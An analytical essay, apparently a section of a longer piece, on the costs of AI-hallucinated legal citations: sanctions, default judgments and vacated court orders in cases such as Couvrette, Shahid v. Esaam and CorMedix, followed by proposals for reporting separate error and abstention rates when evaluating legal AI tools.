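In *Williams v. Honl USA*, an Oregon Court of Appeals case, Lagesen (2026) awarded $8,044.25 to the side that had to answer a brief containing six fake citations, or about $1,340 per citation. The award compensated that side for its time, though the court could not give the time back, according to Mealey's *Oregon Panel Awards $8,044 In Attorney Fees For Responding To Fake Cites* (2026).

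The price was higher in *Couvrette*, the family dispute over a winery that ended in the $110,204.38 sanction. NWSidebar's *Parade of Horribles* (2026) counts 15 fake cases and eight fabricated quotations in the briefs. Vaquill AI's *Oregon AI Sanction* (2026) puts the opponents' share of the sanction at $94,704.38, or about $4,100 per fabrication. That average overstates the cost of finding a fake, since the opponents also had to fight over sanctions and respond to amended briefs that hid the problem.

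Fee awards usually leave out the court's own time. One exception is *Lacey v. State Farm* (2025), in which a special master, an outsider appointed by the court to handle part of a case, dealt with a brief containing nine false or misleading citations and quotations. Vaquill AI reports that two law firms had to pay $26,100 in special master's fees and $5,000 to the defense. If that ratio is typical, the opponent's bill is the smaller part of the cost, but the figures come from a single case with an unusual arrangement.

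Oregon's judges have also set fines by type of error. In *Ringo v. Colquhoun Design Studio, LLC*, Lagesen (2025) fined a lawyer $2,000 on a scale that Law and Crime reports as $500 for every false citation and $1,000 for every invented quotation or misstated rule. The fine is therefore twice as large for the errors that are harder to see. These fines are penalties, not estimates of harm, but they rank the errors in the same order as the table does. The federal judge in *Couvrette* adopted the same scale, then added the opponents' fees because he feared that lawyers would treat fixed fines as a cost of doing business.

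### Clients who lost their cases

The largest losses have fallen on clients. In February 2026, Judge Katherine Polk Failla entered a default judgment against the client of the lawyer in *Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue*, which meant the client lost without a decision on the merits. Her order, published by Law360, describes false citations in three filings, one of which was the lawyer's response to her earlier order to explain the first. She wrote that she objected to his research methods, his refusal to check and his lack of candor, not to AI as such. The client's remaining remedy is presumably to sue the lawyer for malpractice, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawyer's Repeated Filings with AI Hallucinations Lead to Default Judgment Against Client* (2026).

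The plaintiffs in *Couvrette* also lost their claims for good, but the lead plaintiff was less clearly an innocent client. The defendants said she had probably used AI to draft the briefs herself, and ABA Journal reports that her lawyers offered no evidence against this. The plaintiffs have appealed.

These clients lost because somebody caught the fakes, so their losses count as harm from detection. A single dismissed suit could outweigh dozens of fee awards, although much of one side's loss is the other side's gain. An ordinary typing error carries almost no such risk. A client can also lose without anyone catching the fake, when it takes the place of a real case that might have won the argument, but no court opinion would record that loss.

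### False authority in court orders

The law professor Christina Frohock warned in Cronkite News (2025) that hallucinated cases might appear in a court order and "sway an actual dispute between actual parties". By then this had already happened in Georgia, and two federal judges had withdrawn decisions containing false quotations or other errors.

| Order | What was false | How it got there | Outcome |
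|---|---|---|---|
| *Shahid v. Esaam*, a Georgia divorce | Two nonexistent cases | The winning lawyer apparently drafted the order | The appeals court vacated it |
| *Payne v. State*, a Georgia murder case | At least nine nonexistent or misdescribed cases | A prosecutor drafted it with AI | The state's supreme court vacated it |
| *CorMedix*, a federal shareholder suit | Three misreported outcomes and several false quotations | An intern used ChatGPT | The judge withdrew it and later reached the same result |
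| *Jackson Federation of Teachers v. Fitch*, a federal suit in Mississippi | Misquoted state law and people who were not in the case | A law clerk used Perplexity, an AI search tool | The judge replaced it within three days |

In *Shahid v. Esaam* (Watkins, 2025), a woman who had moved to Texas tried to reopen her divorce. She argued that her husband, who had given notice of the suit by publication, had not made a proper effort to find her. The trial court turned her down in an order that relied on two nonexistent cases. Her husband's lawyer had cited both earlier and seems to have prepared the order. When she pointed out the fake cases on appeal, the lawyer did not address them and filed a brief in which 11 of 15 citations were fictitious or irrelevant. One invented case was cited to support a request that she pay her husband's legal fees.

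The appeals court said it could not meaningfully review an order with this defect. It fined the lawyer $2,500, the most it could impose, and sent the case back for a new hearing. The wife had to pay for an appeal to get that hearing.

More was at stake in *Hannah Renee Payne v. The State* (FindLaw). Payne, who is serving life plus 13 years for murder and other crimes, had asked for a new trial. The trial judge refused in September 2025, in an order the prosecutor had largely written. The prosecutor later admitted using AI without checking the citations. In May 2026 the Georgia Supreme Court told the trial court to write a new order without help from either side's lawyers. The justices complained that the fabricated citations had "sidetracked" them from deciding her appeal. They also suspended the prosecutor from practicing before them for six months.

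Both Georgia orders cited nonexistent cases that a quick lookup would have exposed. The citations got through because the judge signed the winning side's draft, a practice The Volokh Conspiracy describes as common in many state courts. The table's 5% chance of escaping detection would be far too low for draft orders like these.

The opinion in *CorMedix* cited real cases but described them incorrectly. Shareholders had accused a drug company of lying about one of its products, and on June 30, 2025, Judge Julien Neals denied the company's request to dismiss the suit. According to ABA Journal's *Federal judge withdraws opinion after lawyer points out fake quotes*, the company's lawyer wrote to him about three decisions that the opinion had treated as helping the shareholders, although the court had dismissed the suit in all three. The opinion also attributed two statements to the company's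 side that nobody had accused them of making.

The false descriptions had already begun to spread. In the three weeks before that letter, plaintiffs suing another drug company had cited the opinion to support their own case. They agreed to withdraw the citation after opposing lawyers pointed out some of the errors.

Neals (2025) explained that a law school intern had used ChatGPT against his rules, and that his staff had mistakenly posted an early draft before anyone had checked its citations. He said its quick withdrawal had prevented any irreparable harm. In his August opinion, he again refused to dismiss the suit, so the errors apparently delayed the company but did not change the ruling. Grassley (2025), the senator who chairs the Judiciary Committee, complained that the new opinion did not mention the old one, but Neals replied that it did so in a footnote.

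Wingate (2025), the judge in the Mississippi case, likewise blamed an unreviewed draft. He said the mistakes had not affected the order's core reasoning, though he was assessing his own order. His clerks now print every cited case from Westlaw and attach it to the final draft.

Someone noticed the false citations in all four cases. A librarian writing for UNC Law Library finds it "somewhat chilling" that the public record contains only cases where someone got caught and a court reported it. An order resting on false authority might still be in force if the losing party could not afford to appeal.

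### How errors spread, with and without AI

The invented *Varghese* opinion from *Mata* shows how easily fake law can enter a trusted database and how easily a publisher can remove it. Castel attached the opinion to his sanctions order with a watermark reading "DO NOT CITE OR QUOTE AS LEGAL AUTHORITY". UNC Law Library recounts that when Westlaw and Lexis added the order in June 2023, they loaded the opinion as ordinary text. They also turned its citations into links, some of which led to other fake cases.

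Within days, both companies had removed the text, added a disclaimer and inserted the fake opinion as an image, which readers can view but not search and which has no working links. Both now try to leave fake citations unlinked in every decision, but they have sometimes mistakenly linked a fake case to the real decision that shares its number. By June 2026 only one other court had cited *Varghese*, in *Fletcher*, as an example of the danger.

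Publishers cannot isolate a misrepresented case in the same way. The decision is real and the link works, so a reader has to compare the decision with what the later court wrote about it.

People passed on errors like that long before language models existed. In 1886 the US Supreme Court decided *Santa Clara County v. Southern Pacific Railroad*, a tax dispute, without ruling in its opinion on whether the Fourteenth Amendment protects corporations as "persons". The Court's reporter wrote in a note that the chief justice had announced before argument that all the justices thought it did. Three years later the Court itself cited the case as having decided the question, and other judges and lawyers did the same for generations. The mistake turned a remark from the bench into a precedent, though it may not have changed any result, since the justices apparently did hold that view.

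The Supreme Court has also made an error because of omitted law. When it struck down the death penalty for raping a child in *Kennedy v. Louisiana* (2008), it counted the federal government among the jurisdictions that did not allow that penalty. The justices and the lawyers on both sides had missed a recent statute that allowed it in military cases. The Court later added a footnote and left the result unchanged.

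Two famous examples show that mistakes about real law can get past a great many expert readers, which supports assuming that such mistakes are likely to go undetected, though two examples cannot show how often they occur. By contrast, the clear human slips that Liu and colleagues found in older appeal briefs, such as "216 F.3d" for "276 F.3d", probably misled nobody.

### What an evaluation of legal AI should report

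If harm depends so heavily on the type of error, an evaluation needs a separate rate for each type. In a notice, the Oregon Judicial Department tells people who use AI to verify that the cases exist, that the quotations are in them, and that any paraphrase is "objectively reasonable in light of what the case actually says". An evaluator could publish an error rate for each of these checks. Graders could also use the wording on paraphrases as a workable standard, so they would not have to count every debatable reading as an error.

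The evaluation should also have lawyers do the same tasks with the same databases and amount of time. Without their results, nobody can tell whether a 5% error rate is worse than what a client would otherwise get.

A comparison of error rates should also count the errors that remain after normal checking, because only those can mislead the court. Suppose one tool produces five nonexistent cases in every 100 citations and another produces three misrepresented ones. A hurried lawyer who looks up every case but reads only a third of them would remove all five of the first tool's errors but leave two of the second tool's three, so the first tool would produce the safer brief despite its higher error rate.

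Finally, an evaluation should measure whether a tool will decline to answer when it has no good authority. Demir's *Commit or Abstain?* tests this with 5,314 questions from a larger dataset called CaseHOLD. In 1,670 of them, none of the holdings offered was correct for the cited case, so the right answer was "none of these". Demir also ran all the questions in their original form, which always included a correct holding and had no "none of these" option.

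| Model | Accuracy on the original test | Picked a holding when none was correct | Chose "none" when a correct one was there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 88.2% | 37.8% | 4.2% |
| pplx-decider | 88.1% | 56.5% | 1.8% |
| Jev | 78.3% | 30.1% | 26.2% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 75.2% | 81.1% | 2.6% |

Ordinary accuracy doesn't show a buyer how often a model picks a wrong holding when none of the options is right. Gemini and pplx-decider are nearly tied on ordinary accuracy, but pplx-decider made that mistake about one and a half times as often. Jev and Claude Haiku are three points apart on accuracy, but Haiku made the mistake almost three times as often as Jev.

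Demir scores each system by adding its unnecessary reviews to *k* times its wrong citations, where *k* is how many times worse a wrong citation is than an unnecessary review. On the questions he kept back for this comparison, Gemini alone gave a wrong citation 18.4% of the time and sent 3.0% to a person unnecessarily. Accepting its answers only when pplx-decider agreed changed those figures to 9.4% and 12.7%. The second check is therefore worth having whenever

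18.4*k* + 3.0 > 9.4*k* + 12.7

which means whenever *k* is above about 1.1.

Demir knows of no measurement of *k* in legal research and uses 1, 5 and 10 as illustrative values. It could be much higher. The invented figures at the start of this section imply about $14,450 of expected harm from each misrepresented case that reaches a court, while a ten-minute lookup costs $50 at $300 an hour. Even if the lawyer caught nine out of ten such errors before filing, *k* would be about 29. At *k* = 10, the best arrangement for most pairs of models already sends more than half of the questions to a person, and wrong citations fall to about 2% or less.

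The experiment has limits as a model for other evaluations. No lawyers took the test, so it has no human baseline. Demir also chose how often the right answer would be missing, and the share of wrong citations would change if it were missing more or less often in practice. Real authority can also fail in other ways, such as when a later court has overruled it.

### The case for a single hallucination rate

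One reasonable argument for keeping a single number is that few people will study four separate rates before asking a chatbot for help, and one high number may be enough to make them check. A single rate can also track change over time. Liu and colleagues, who want AI companies to treat legal hallucination rates as a top priority even for their free models, measured one rate in the same way across eight ChatGPT models and found that the early improvement had not lasted.

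A single rate works well as a warning if it covers a narrow and fixed set of errors. The rate from Liu and colleagues does, because it counts only nonexistent citations and case-name mismatches. A rate that combines all errors can fall even as the expected harm rises. For example, if a new model cut the nonexistent cases in the opening table from 20 to 5 but doubled the misrepresented ones from 10 to 20, total errors of these two types would fall by 17%, from 30 to 25. The expected harm would rise from $221,500 to $308,250.

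### People who would otherwise have no help

Chatbots also have benefits, which this comparison has so far left out. A tenant or divorced parent who cannot afford a lawyer and would otherwise file nothing may get an explanation of the law and a readable document from a chatbot. The evidence that this help wins cases is weak. According to Law360 Pulse's headline on Shah and Levy's study, AI had increased filings by self-represented people but not their success in court. But people can benefit without winning a judgment, for example by answering a lawsuit on time or getting a fairer settlement, and some of the new filers may have had weaker cases to begin with.

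Suppose the help is worth $2,000 on average to a person with no lawyer. At the rate Liu and colleagues measured, a GPT-5.1 draft with 11 citations would contain about 0.7 bad ones. If all of those were nonexistent cases, the expected harm would be about $2,800, based on the figures in the opening table. The user gets the benefit, while the court and the opponent bear most of the harm. If the opponent has no lawyer either, the fakes are less likely to be discovered.

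But most of the help does not depend on the citations. A clear account of the facts and of what the person wants from the court could be nearly as useful without any cases in it, so a model that flagged any case it could not confirm would remove most of the harm with little loss to the user.

Liu and colleagues also suggest that courts screen filings automatically as they arrive. If software and a clerk could identify a nonexistent case for $50 instead of $3,000, the expected harm from the same draft would drop to about $760, well below the $2,000 benefit. The litigant could then correct the document before the opponent spent anything on it. Screening would help much less with misrepresented cases, because someone would still have to read them.
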